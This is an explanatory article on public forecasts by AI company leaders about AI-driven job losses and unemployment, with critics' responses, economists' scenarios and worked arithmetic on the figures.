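# What AI lab leaders have predicted about job losses and unemployment

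## Dario Amodei's warning of May 2025 and the first replies

Since 2023 the heads of the leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies have publicly forecast how many jobs AI will eliminate, and how soon. The best-known forecast came in May 2025 from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Four other leaders have also made forecasts. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and now belongs to his rocket company, SpaceX. Demis Hassabis heads Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Mustafa Suleyman heads Microsoft AI.

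The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force that has no job and is looking for one. The labour force is everyone who is working or looking for work, so someone who loses a job and stops looking is no longer counted as unemployed. Displacement means the loss of a job, or of the demand for it, because AI does the work. It includes dismissals and junior posts that employers decide not to advertise.

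Much of the argument about Amodei's forecast is about whether software that takes over some of the tasks in a job will reduce the number of people employed to do it. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's own research institute, defines a task as a type of work, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history. A job is a bundle of tasks. A junior lawyer, for example, reviews contracts but also talks to clients and chases missing documents. If software takes over the reviewing, the firm may keep as many junior lawyers as before, or it may employ fewer.

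### The Axios interview

The warning appeared on 28 May 2025 in *Behind the Curtain*, a column on the US news site Axios, under the headline "A white-collar bloodbath". "Bloodbath" is Axios's word. The reporters also paraphrased Amodei's forecast rather than quoting him, writing that AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and raise unemployment to 10–20% in the next one to five years. They paraphrased the list of fields at risk too, which covered technology, finance, law, consulting and other white-collar professions.

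Amodei's direct quotations in the Axios article are urgent but mostly contain no numbers. He said of the workers concerned, "Most of them are unaware that this is about to happen", and said that AI companies "have a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming". The one quotation with a figure for joblessness describes what Axios presented as a very possible scenario, in which cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10% a year, the budget balances, "and 20% of people don't have jobs". The 20% is therefore Amodei's own figure, given as the downside of a scenario, while the loss of half of entry-level jobs, the 10% unemployment figure and the dates come from the reporters' paraphrase. Two weeks later, an Anthropic spokesperson said that Amodei had raised concerns about entry-level jobs and "stands by these positions".

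Nobody in the article defines an entry-level white-collar job. Amodei came closest on CNN the next day. According to Maruf's *Takeaways from Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's CNN interview*, the skills he had in mind were summarising a document, turning a set of sources into a report and writing computer code, at which AI was already "as good as a smart college student". Amodei also told CNN that there was no exact timeline.

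The forecast changed as other people repeated it. On the day Axios published it, Morris (2025), in *Anthropic CEO warns AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs*, gave the deadline as "within five years", which drops the early end of the range. A human-resources magazine wrote that unemployment would rise "by up to 20%" instead of to that level. A month later Altman argued against the idea that "half the jobs" would be gone, a far larger claim than the one Axios printed.

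Amodei's reasoning starts from how people use AI. Axios cited Anthropic research that people then used AI models mainly for augmentation, where the AI helps a person do a task. Axios expected companies to move towards automation, where the AI does the task, and Amodei said this would take "as little as a couple of years or less". On CNN he said that about 60% of use was augmentation and 40% was automation, with automation growing. Korinek and colleagues cite a later count of Claude conversations in which automation appeared to make up about half of use on the Claude website and about three quarters of use through the interface that companies build into their own software. These figures are shares of AI use, so automation's share can rise quickly even while companies use AI for only a small part of their work.

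In Axios's account of how the losses would happen, employers first stop opening new posts, then stop filling vacant ones, and finally replace people with agents, which are AI systems that carry out work on their own. Hiring would therefore fall before any wave of layoffs, and job applicants would suffer first.

Amodei's proposed remedies included warning people, teaching them to use AI, briefing Congress, retraining and taxes. The most specific was a "token tax". Tokens are the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure and bill the use of their models. The government would collect perhaps 3% of the revenue from this use and redistribute it. Amodei said the tax was "not in my economic interest". Axios added that it could raise trillions of dollars if AI advances as Amodei expects. Raising $1 trillion at 3% would require about $33 trillion in AI revenue, roughly what the US economy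 produces in a year, so Axios must have meant a total over many years or a far larger economy.

### The forecast in numbers of people

The US labour force is about 170 million people, and unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The calculation below applies these two figures to the range.

| Unemployment rate | People unemployed | Increase over 4.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2% | 7.1 million | – |
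| 10% | 17 million | about 10 million |
| 20% | 34 million | about 27 million |

Korinek and colleagues note that the yearly unemployment rate peaked slightly below 10% after the global financial crisis and at about 8% in the Covid-19 recession. The bottom of Amodei's range is therefore a little worse than the worst year after the 2008 crash. Duffy pointed out in *Why this leading AI CEO is warning the tech could cause mass unemployment* that the US last came near 20% briefly, at the height of the pandemic.

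The forecast's two figures, for lost entry-level white-collar jobs and for unemployment, are only loosely consistent. If all the additional unemployed came from the lost half of those jobs and none found other work, 10% unemployment would require about 20 million such jobs to start with, which is conceivable. Unemployment of 20% would require about 54 million, a third of all jobs in the country, and entry-level office work is surely not that common. Reaching 20% would also take heavy losses among experienced workers, or a recession that spreads job losses more widely. Axios did not explain how the two figures were connected.

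Counted from publication, Amodei's one to five years run from May 2026 to May 2030. The first date has passed without a jump in the unemployment rate, and the forecast stays open for another three and a half years. Amodei said "could" and gave no probability, so even a low rate in May 2030 would not strictly prove him wrong, though it would make the warning look badly judged.

### The charge of marketing

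CNN (2025), in its Nightcap newsletter of 30 May, called Amodei a salesman with an interest in making the product "appear inevitable and so powerful it's scary". The interview came days after Anthropic released a major update to Claude. More damagingly, the newsletter pointed out that Amodei had cited no research or evidence for the 50% figure.

Tracey Follows, a futurist whom Duffy quoted, thought the warning was motivated partly by a wish to tell the truth and partly by concern for reputation and market position. Follows added that an early warning protects the company, because Anthropic can say it had warned everyone if mass unemployment arrives.

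Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, criticized Amodei more harshly at the VivaTech trade show in Paris on 11 June 2025. Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says*, reported that Huang interpreted Amodei as saying AI is so frightening, expensive and powerful that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed this and had argued for a national transparency standard that would bind all AI developers, including Anthropic.

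Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also attacked Amodei that month, in the same week as Huang. The Decoder's *Nvidia's Huang disputes Anthropic CEO's claim* reported that LeCun called Amodei "deluded about the dangers and power of current AI systems" and suggested he was either dishonest or had a superiority complex. LeCun's post was about AI's dangers in general, so it bears only partly on this dispute. He answered the jobs forecast directly in April 2026, advising people to ignore Amodei, Altman and LeCun himself on the subject and listen to economists (Business Today, 2026).

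Amodei anticipated this criticism in the Axios interview. He imagined critics saying "You're just hyping it up", and replied that they should ask themselves, "what if they're right?" He repeated the forecast in a *60 Minutes* interview that CBS broadcast in November 2025. According to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, he was also asked about the criticism that Anthropic's approach amounts to "safety theater". He answered that some of what the company says "can be verified now" and some depends on the future, and that "we're calling it as best we can". Fortune (2025) reported that he also conceded in the interview that "no one" had elected the heads of AI companies to make such decisions.

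Amodei's motive does little to settle the matter, because most of his critics in the industry also had commercial interests. OpenAI competes with Anthropic for business customers, and Nvidia's sales depend on the public welcoming AI. The complaint about evidence is harder to dismiss. In his replies, Amodei addressed his sincerity but did not show where the 50% figure comes from.

### Whether new jobs will replace the old ones

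Mark Cuban, the technology investor, replied in a post within hours of the article. Entrepreneur's *'Original White Collar Displacements'* quoted him recalling that the US once had more than two million secretaries, as well as separate staff to take dictation. Those jobs disappeared, and Cuban expected new companies to "increase TOTAL employment" this time too. Huang argued similarly in Paris that some jobs become obsolete, but companies that grow more productive hire more people. In July he allowed one exception, a world that "runs out of ideas", according to *Jensen Huang says AI isn't likely to cause mass layoffs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

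OpenAI gave the fullest reply. In June 2025 the hosts of the podcast Hard Fork asked Altman and Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, on stage whether they agreed with Amodei. According to Barchart, Altman said no and Lightcap gave the reasons. Lightcap said OpenAI worked with businesses of every kind and had seen no evidence that they were replacing entry-level workers wholesale. He also cited earlier changes in work, saying that about 40% of Americans worked in agriculture in 1900 and 2% do today, and that Microsoft Excel displaced a great many jobs but nobody now wishes it didn't exist.

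Despite the flat "no", Altman conceded that some whole categories of jobs might disappear, that the pain would be real, and that the change would probably come faster than earlier ones. But he did not accept that demand for work would run out. He said a software company might make a hundred times as much product with ten times as many people. He also expected society's inertia to slow the change, even if the technology were ready.

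Altman and Lightcap also disagreed with Amodei about who is at risk. Altman expected entry-level people to do best because they are the most fluent with the tools. Lightcap said the employees who worry companies are those who have done a routine job for 30 years. This disagreement can be tested with employment figures by age.

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, told a conference in Washington on 10 June 2025 that it is "very hard to replace a human job entirely" and easier to replace pieces of one, as Struyk reported for CNN. "I don't think we're going to have 20% unemployment," Sacks said. In August he returned to the theme in a long post on X, which Lichtenberg (2025) covered in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*.

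Amodei responds that the past is a poor guide. Amodei told CNN on 29 May that people had adapted to earlier technologies, but that this one "looks faster, it looks harder to adapt to, it's broader". Amodei repeated on *60 Minutes* that the effect would be broad and faster than before, and in a January 2026 essay called AI a "general labor substitute", meaning that it can replace human work across most occupations at once. The economist Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, later the lead author of the Anthropic working paper, wrote in an email to Duffy that the economy has always created new jobs, but that this time intelligent machines "will be able to do the new jobs as well".

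Lightcap's farm example can also be used against him, because the shift was slow. The farm share of employment fell by 38 percentage points over about 125 years, or 0.3 points a year, and most of those who left had decades or a whole generation to do it. Amodei forecast that unemployment would rise by 6 to 16 points within five years. The historical record of new work is also weaker than Cuban's example of secretaries suggests. Korinek and colleagues cite research in which new tasks for people roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987, but were only about half as numerous from then until 2017. There was still plenty of new work in those later decades, and unemployment did not climb steadily, but the replacement of old tasks by new ones had slowed well before chatbots.

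After the *60 Minutes* broadcast, Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, played down the forecast. It quoted an estimate that losing half of all entry-level white-collar jobs over five years would equal about six weeks of normal churn in the US labour market, as people leave jobs and start others. The comparison is useful for scale, but normal churn is harmless because most people who leave a job soon have another. If junior jobs vanish across many professions at once, the people who lose them will all be looking for work in the same shrunken market. Reason also cited a Stanford study that found employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 6% between late 2022 and September 2025. The magazine judged this disappointing for recent graduates but far short of an apocalypse.

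### Growth of 10% with unemployment of 20%

Several critics saw a contradiction in Amodei's scenario of a booming economy with a fifth of people out of work. CNN's newsletter asked how the economy could grow so fast "when the jobless masses can't afford to buy anything". Sacks saw the same contradiction in the views of what he called the "doomer cult", according to HCAMag's *White House AI czar downplays AI's impact on employment*.

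The labour economist Aaron Sojourner told CNN that 10% growth with 20% unemployment is possible in theory but would take a jump of about 30% in labour productivity, the output of each hour of work. If unemployment rises from 4.2% to 20%, the employed share of the labour force drops from 95.8% to 80%, so employment falls to 0.835 of its former level. If output grows by 10% in the same year, output per worker must rise by a factor of 1.10 ÷ 0.835, or 1.32. If the change took five years, with output growing by 10% each year, output would rise by a factor of 1.61 and output per worker by a factor of 1.61 ÷ 0.835, or 1.93. That would require productivity to grow by about 14% a year. Sojourner noted that it grew by 2% to 3% a year during the spread of computers in the 1980s and 1990s.

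Amodei has not backed away from this warning. On 20 January 2026, PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Could Increase Both Economic Growth and Unemployment* reported him as saying that AI could bring an unprecedented combination of very high growth and very high unemployment, along with more inequality. In its June 2026 economic policy framework, Anthropic (2026) likewise treated sharing the gains as a bigger problem than growth.

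The working paper by Korinek and colleagues, published in September 2026, shows how fast growth and high unemployment can occur together. In the most extreme of its three scenarios, output is growing at 15.4% a year by the start of 2030, while unemployment is 11.9% overall and 17.9% among workers from management, professional, sales and office jobs. This is possible because the owners of capital receive the gains. Their income ends up 81% higher than it would have been without AI, while workers' total income barely changes.

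The economists' extreme scenario relies on strong assumptions: AI affects 30% of all tasks in the economy by 2030, it does nine tenths of that work without a person, no new tasks for people appear, and displaced workers find it very hard to move into other occupations. Even then, unemployment reaches only the lower part of Amodei's range for the whole workforce. The middle scenario, with milder assumptions, has growth of 5.4% and unemployment of only 4.6%. The economists do not assign probabilities to any of their three scenarios. Their model also omits the effect that CNN asked about, in which people who lose their jobs spend less and so cause others to lose theirs.

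### The political response

Republicans disagreed among themselves from the start. Steve Bannon, an official in Trump's first term who hosts the *War Room* podcast, told Axios for the original article that administrative, managerial and technology jobs for people under 30 "are going to be eviscerated". He expected these job losses to be a major issue in the 2028 presidential campaign. Less than two weeks later, Sacks, speaking for the White House, said he expected no wave of unemployment.

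In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, went much further than a 3% tax with a bill that would give the government 50% ownership of AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, opposed the bill but admitted that the idea appealed even to conservatives. He blamed that appeal on the chief executives of AI companies, who he said had talked up the enormous risks of their technology without explaining what good it might do.

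## What Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Suleyman forecast up to February 2026

### Altman on jobs that will disappear

Sam Altman was predicting job losses two years before Amodei spoke to Axios. In May 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was good at "doing tasks, not jobs". He added that it would entirely automate some jobs, and that the new jobs would be much better. He was blunter in The Atlantic that July, complaining that many people in AI pretend it will only supplement workers. "Jobs are definitely going to go away, full stop," he said. He did not say how many jobs would go or when.

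In July 2025, at a Federal Reserve conference in Washington on capital rules for large banks, Altman said some areas of work would be "totally, totally gone" and gave customer support as his example. He said callers now reach an AI that can do everything a company's human agents could, without phone menus, transfers or mistakes. He set no deadline, since he thought the technology already worked. He was more cautious about medicine. He considered ChatGPT a better diagnostician than most doctors, but didn't want to trust his own health to it without a human doctor involved.

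The US has about 2.8 million customer service representatives, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If all of them lost their jobs and none found other work, the unemployment rate would rise by about 1.6 percentage points. So although Altman's forecast is drastic for this occupation, it implies a far smaller rise in overall unemployment than Amodei's.

The experience of Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best evidence against Altman's "totally gone". In early 2024, Klarna announced that its AI assistant, built with OpenAI, was doing the work of 700 support agents. In May 2025, two months before Altman's remarks, its chief executive said cost-cutting had lowered the quality of service, and the company began recruiting people again. Klarna also kept the assistant, so its experience doesn't rule out large job losses.

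Altman believes new work replaces old work because people keep finding new things to want. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he accepted that whole classes of jobs would disappear. He imagined a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago who looks at modern office workers and thinks they have "fake jobs". Altman expects the jobs of the distant future to look just as fake to people today, but to feel important to the people doing them.

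Altman was more specific about speed in a September 2025 interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson. He said he had heard that about half of all jobs change significantly every 75 years. He expected AI to squeeze much of that change into a short period, without raising the long-run rate very much.

### Musk on a world where work is optional

Elon Musk expects that eventually nobody will need a job, as he told Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, in November 2023. In May 2024, he told the VivaTech conference in Paris that "in a benign scenario probably none of us will have a job", according to *Elon Musk predicts jobs will become ‘kinda like a hobby’* (Pringle, 2024). He thought this scenario "probably 80% likely" but gave no date for it. AI and robots would provide all the goods and services anyone wanted, and people could still work as a hobby.

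Musk's 80% seems to be his estimate of the chance that advanced AI turns out well for people, rather than the chance that jobs disappear. His alternative to the benign scenario was one in which humanity is in "deep trouble". He did not describe a future in which AI stalls and most people carry on working.

In the benign scenario, people would live on what Musk called "universal high income". He contrasted it with universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone whether or not they work, which Altman has advocated. Rogelberg (2026) pointed out in *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be* that Musk has not explained how the high income would work.

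At the US-Saudi Investment Forum in Washington in November 2025, Musk said, "My prediction is that work will be optional," and he expected this within 10 to 20 years. He said millions of robots would do the necessary work, and he compared having a job to growing vegetables in the backyard, which is harder than buying them but which some people enjoy. Musk has a large commercial interest in this forecast, because he wants 80% of Tesla's value to come from its Optimus humanoid robots. Rogelberg noted that production of the robots had been continually delayed.

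Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, agrees with Musk that work is heading toward full automation but doubts his dates. Her main reason is the cost of robots. Software has quickly become cheaper, with companies paying $2.50 per million tokens in April 2025, down from $10 a year earlier, but robots remain expensive and highly specialized. Marinescu also argued that people have been building machines on an industrial scale for a couple of centuries, and that progress tends to get harder in a technology that old. *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be*, a notice from her school, Penn SP2, summarized her view that the timeline is "unrealistic".

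Her objection is strong against a forecast about all work, since the work of nurses, plumbers and warehouse staff can't become optional without capable and affordable machines, but it is weak against forecasts about office work, which needs only software. A humanoid robot is also meant to avoid the specialization she describes, because one design would do many jobs. It is not yet clear whether Optimus can do that at a reasonable price.

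Samuel Solomon, a labour economist at Temple University, asked who would benefit. He told Rogelberg that AI has created a great deal of wealth, but that even if everyone agreed a universal income was necessary, finding the political will to pay for it would be a separate problem. Paying each of about 340 million Americans $50,000 a year would cost $17 trillion, roughly half of what the US economy now produces. Musk would presumably answer that robots will make the economy many times larger, which would make the payments affordable. But the owners of the robots would still receive the income first, and Musk's forecast leaves out that a government would have to tax it and share it out.

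Anton Korinek, the economist who doubted in 2025 that new jobs would save workers, raised a different difficulty. He told Rogelberg that people get much of their satisfaction from relationships, most of which now come from work. Musk himself asked in 2024 whether life has meaning if machines do everything better, and suggested that people might give meaning to AI.

Between May 2024 and January 2026 Musk grew more confident. He added a date, stopped mentioning the 80%, and began giving financial advice based on the forecast. When the investor Ray Dalio donated to savings accounts for American children in late 2025, Musk replied that there would be "no poverty in the future and so no need to save money", according to *Musk predicts AI will create 'universal high income'* (Fox Business). In January 2026 he predicted on a podcast that Tesla's robots would outnumber human surgeons within the decade.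 *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* (Angelo, 2026) reports that he also said at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos that AI matching human intelligence could arrive that year.

### Hassabis on junior jobs and on what follows

Demis Hassabis has been the calmest of the five about jobs in the next few years. In a CNN interview at the SXSW festival in London a week after Amodei's warning, he worried more about the technology falling into the wrong hands and autonomous models lacking the guardrails to keep them under control than about job losses (Eadicicco and Stewart, *Google’s DeepMind CEO has two worries when it comes to AI*). In the same month, *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years* (Burleigh, 2025) reported his view that new tools would create new jobs. He also thought that some work, such as nursing, should stay with people.

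Hassabis gave his fullest account on 20 January 2026 at Davos, where he shared a stage with Amodei. In the near term he expected the usual effects of a breakthrough technology, with some jobs disrupted and "even more valuable, perhaps more meaningful jobs" created. But like Amodei, he expected junior workers to be affected first, with effects on junior posts and internships beginning in 2026. The World Economic Forum's *3 messages to young people from leaders at Davos* (2026) quoted him as saying there was already "some evidence" of this, "maybe like a slowdown in hiring", and that people at Google DeepMind could feel it too.

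They disagreed about how serious the loss of openings would be. Hassabis thought cheap and powerful AI tools could more than make up for it. He would tell undergraduates to become extremely proficient with these tools, which he thought might serve them better than a traditional internship. This is good advice for one student but less convincing as a remedy for a whole generation, because if every applicant masters the same tools, none gains an advantage over the others. An internship also gives a student an employer who knows their work.

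On the same day, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis about Amodei's forecast. He said his own estimate would be "a lot longer" than five years, according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), a summary of the interview. His reason was that AI was still "jagged", meaning excellent at some things and poor at others. He argued that people can hand over a task and forget about it only if the AI does all of it reliably, and that 95% isn't enough. Until then, in his view, AI assists people instead of replacing them.

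The argument explains why a type of job would survive, but employers could still need fewer people to do it. If AI does 95% of the work of 20 junior analysts, the remaining 5% of each job adds up to one analyst's work, so the employer could keep one person and dismiss 19. The employer would need to keep more of them if the AI's mistakes were so hard to spot that people had to check everything, which is close to Hassabis's point, or if the employer wanted far more analysis than before.

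Hassabis relied on the second possibility when he spoke to Wired in May 2026. PC Gamer reported him as saying that if engineers become three or four times more productive, Google wants to do "three or four times more stuff". He said companies that cut engineers because of AI lack imagination. His reasoning fits Google's engineers well, because Google has a long list of things it would like to build. It fits payroll clerks less well, because a company only needs as many payslips as it has staff, even if its clerks become more productive.

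He also questioned other leaders' motives in that interview. He said he had no idea why people spoke with such certainty about mass job losses, and suggested that they might have "an ulterior motive", such as "raising money or whatever", according to CXM's *The AI Job Displacement Narrative Is Shifting. Employee Anxiety Isn’t*. Huang had made a similar accusation against Amodei a year earlier. It was more striking from Hassabis, because he doesn't run a chip business and had agreed with much of what Amodei said at Davos, although Google does compete with Anthropic for customers.

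Hassabis is calm only about the period before artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have. He said at Davos that what happens to work after that is "uncharted territory". According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he hoped society would find ways to share the new wealth more fairly, but was unsure it had the right institutions. He was surprised that so few professional economists were working on the problem. The loss of the meaning and purpose that people get from their jobs kept him up at night, and he thought it might be harder to solve than the economics. He was still optimistic, and pointed out that people already do many things, from art to extreme sports, for reasons other than money.

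At Davos, Hassabis said new and better jobs would probably be created over the next five years, or until about January 2031. He also held to his estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade, so by his own odds there is an even chance that this calm period ends before the five years are over. Amodei said on stage that, apart from the timing, he might be "saying the same thing Demis is". Hassabis said that even five to ten years "isn't a lot of time", and that a somewhat slower pace might be good for society.

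The following month he predicted a "renaissance", but only after a shakeout of 10 or 15 years (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead*). In June 2026 he told an audience at Stanford that AGI would be like the Industrial Revolution, but ten times bigger and ten times faster (McDowell, 2026). The Industrial Revolution forced many craft workers out of their trades, so the comparison doesn't suggest an easy transition.

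Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind on 5 August 2026 to become its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). In his message to staff, which Google published in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, he described AGI as "close at hand". His view of jobs before AGI had changed little since June 2025, though he had become more critical of those who forecast mass losses. Because his reassurance about jobs applies only until AGI arrives, it covers less time the closer he thinks AGI is.

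### Suleyman on tasks and jobs

Mustafa Suleyman gave the shortest deadline of the five, though he had earlier spoken in terms of decades. At Davos in January 2024, when he ran the start-up Inflection AI, he called AI models "fundamentally labor replacing tools" over the long term, as Fortune (2024) reported. In a November 2025 podcast interview, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he discussed structural unemployment by 2050.

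In a video interview that the Financial Times posted on 12 February 2026, Suleyman told the paper's editor, Roula Khalaf, that he expected AI to reach "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks". He described white-collar work as sitting at a computer as a lawyer, an accountant, a project manager or a marketing person, and predicted that "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months, which puts the deadline between February and August 2027. The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* printed the passage in full.

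Suleyman argued that as computing power grows exponentially, models will write code better than most human programmers. He said that software engineers were already using AI for the vast majority of their code, and he expected the same to happen in other professions because organizations would be able to design an AI for any job function. Angelo quoted him as saying that creating a new model would be "like creating a podcast or writing a blog".

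The Financial Times kept the word "tasks" in its post about the interview, as did The Decoder in its headline, but other outlets did not. Fortune's headline on Angelo's article gave 18 months "for all white-collar work to be automated by AI", which changed "most" to "all" and "tasks" to "work". TechRadar's *I think we’re going to have a human-level performance on most* said AI would be able to replace white-collar "job roles" in that time. TechSpot told readers that almost everyone who uses a computer at work could be at risk, and presented the forecast as a faster version of Amodei's. By May, when the story was circulating again, a University of Technology Sydney article attacking AI hype said Suleyman had given people 12 to 18 months before AI completely absorbed their jobs (UTS, 2026).

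Suleyman corrected this in June 2026 on Decoder, a podcast from The Verge. "I said 'tasks'," he told the host. "So that does not mean jobs." He gave sending an email, talking to a colleague and putting together a PowerPoint as examples of tasks, according to Telecom Live's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman clarifies months after warning*. He said AI would help lawyers, accountants and project managers work faster and would not push them out. Windows Central's *Microsoft AI chief backtracks on job loss fears* reported the correction, but still described the original forecast as being about eliminating white-collar jobs.

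He was right about what he had said, but his clarification also added a new claim. In February he said that AI would fully automate most of these tasks. If it does, a law firm will keep all its lawyers only if it takes on many more cases or finds them other work. Suleyman's June statement that people will keep their jobs is therefore a second forecast, and it depends on demand for their services. His boss, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, had already given a reason to expect this. The Decoder reported in February that Nadella thought new and more demanding tasks would replace the automated ones.

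Mousicos (2026), in *AI Leaders Are No Longer Predicting A ‘Jobs Apocalypse’*, counted Suleyman as the latest of several AI leaders to reverse their forecasts. "Reverse" is a little strong, since he changed his emphasis but did not withdraw the prediction about tasks or its deadline. He may have had a political reason for the change. In the same podcast, The Verge's *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*, the host also asked him about AI's poor polling and the political pushback against it.

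Critics could dispute even the narrower forecast. Angelo cited a 2025 Thomson Reuters report in which lawyers, accountants and auditors were using AI for selected tasks, such as document review, with only marginal productivity gains. He also cited a study in which AI made software developers about 20% slower. That study tested early-2025 tools, so it is weak evidence of what AI will do in 2027. The Thomson Reuters finding is more relevant because it concerns how slowly professions adopt AI, and better models alone don't remove that delay.

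Sarah O'Connor, a Financial Times columnist, made a more durable objection in *A meeting a day keeps the robots away* (September 2026), arguing that forecasts that AI will soon automate white-collar work show how little the forecasters appreciate what other people's jobs involve. Suleyman's list of tasks illustrates the problem. An AI can write the email and build the slides, but a project manager often talks to a colleague to find out why the work is late, or to persuade them to finish it.

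## How Amodei and Altman restated their forecasts in 2026

### Amodei's reasons for expecting AI to differ from earlier machines

The Axios article of May 2025 gave Amodei's conclusion but little of his reasoning. He set out the reasoning on 26 January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay (Kahn, 2026). In its section on jobs, he repeated his forecast for entry-level jobs and its time range, but left out the unemployment figure. He added that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet, and complained that some people had missed the time range and thought he was describing the present.

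Amodei would "bet pretty strongly against" AI following the same course as farm machinery, though he agrees that there is no fixed amount of work to go round. In his account, machines helped farm workers for a long time before replacing them. Better ploughs made farmers more efficient and raised their pay. Threshing machines and seed drills then took over whole parts of the job, and farmers did more of what remained. Even when machines do 90% of the work, a person can do ten times as much of the other 10%. Eventually tractors and combine harvesters did nearly everything and farm employment collapsed, but people moved to factories and later to offices.

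One reason Amodei gives is the speed of AI progress. He wrote that in two years, AI models went from barely completing a line of code to writing nearly all the code for some engineers, including some at Anthropic, and that people can't retrain that fast. He admits that speed alone would only make the transition more painful, and that the labour market could still recover.

Amodei's argument for lasting losses depends more on the range of work AI can do. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law require similar general abilities, so graduates who couldn't find work in one field could once try the other two. AI is advancing in all three at once, and he expects it to be good at any new jobs that appear too. This is why he calls it a "general labor substitute".

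He also thinks AI is overtaking less able people first and then more able ones, as Anthropic's models did when they went from mediocre to very strong coders. If so, AI will displace people of lower intellectual ability in every profession, and ability is harder to change than skills. He fears that they could become an unemployed or very badly paid "underclass". This is the weakest of his reasons. Less than a week earlier, Hassabis had described AI as "jagged", meaning that it does some hard tasks better than easy ones. Such a system doesn't overtake people in order of ability, and it could displace highly able specialists first.

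Amodei's remaining reason is that AI companies work to close the gaps that machines leave for people. If loading a machine takes 1% of the effort of making widgets by hand, workers can load machines and make 100 times as many widgets. But after every release, AI companies look for such gaps and train the next model on tasks that expose them. Early image models, for example, drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, and many people wrongly thought this weakness was permanent. The argument is convincing for gaps in skill, but less so when a client wants a human to take responsibility for a decision, because further training can't meet that need.

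Amodei agrees that some companies will take years to adopt AI, but says his one-to-five-year forecast already allows for this. He expects AI to be technically able to do most or all jobs in much less than five years. He also expects start-ups to help slow companies adopt AI, or to take their customers. Physical jobs may be safer for a while, but he thinks AI will speed up the development of robots. He is less sure that the need for a human touch will protect jobs, citing his sister, who had medical problems during a pregnancy and found that Claude had a better bedside manner than her care providers.

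### The dispute over comparative advantage

The objection economists know best is comparative advantage. Two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can specialize in what it does best relative to the other things it could do. Amodei replies that this logic starts to fail if AI is thousands of times more productive than people. Even tiny transaction costs could then make trading with a person not worthwhile, and wages could be very low.

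The economics blogger Noah Smith defends the objection in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 post that he has since republished with clarifications. Smith accepts that AI may become better than people at every task. His argument depends on the world's limited computing power, which constrains AI but not people. Suppose an AI working as a doctor for an hour produces $1,000 of value, while a human doctor produces $200. If the same computing power would produce $2,000 in electrical engineering, using it for the appointment loses $1,000, so the AI should do the engineering and the human should see the patient.

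Smith's critics usually reply that computing will become extremely cheap. He answers that more AI makes society richer, and a richer society wants more of whatever AI does best, so computing always has a better use than replacing the doctor.

The doctor could have work and still be paid little. In Smith's example, an AI appointment is worth five times as much as hers, so patients who compare value for money will pay her at most a fifth of what the AI costs. While the computing is worth $2,000 elsewhere, that limit is $400, so she can charge the full $200 her work is worth. If the computing were worth only $50 elsewhere, she could charge at most $10. Smith and Amodei therefore disagree mainly about how scarce computing will be compared with its uses. Smith points out that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, which suggests that computing will stay scarce. He doesn't address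 Amodei's point that working with people takes time and effort, for example to explain a task to them and check the result.

Smith claims only that plentiful, well-paid jobs are possible. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but motor vehicles made better use of the city land and human care that horses needed, and the horse population fell. People and AI both need energy, so Smith favours some limit on how much energy and land data centres can use. He also worries about the transition. If medicine passed from people to AI and back within ten years, medical schools would decline in between. His argument assumes an economy where AI can already do everything, so it offers little comfort about the five years Amodei's forecast covers.

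### If AI does 90% of a job

On 5 May 2026 Amodei appeared with Jamie Dimon, chief executive of the bank JPMorgan Chase, at an Anthropic briefing on financial services in New York. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported a more hopeful argument from him. If AI automates 90% of a job, Amodei said, "the 10% kind of expands to be 100% of what people do", and their productivity rises about tenfold. He credited the economist Alex Imas and Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo.

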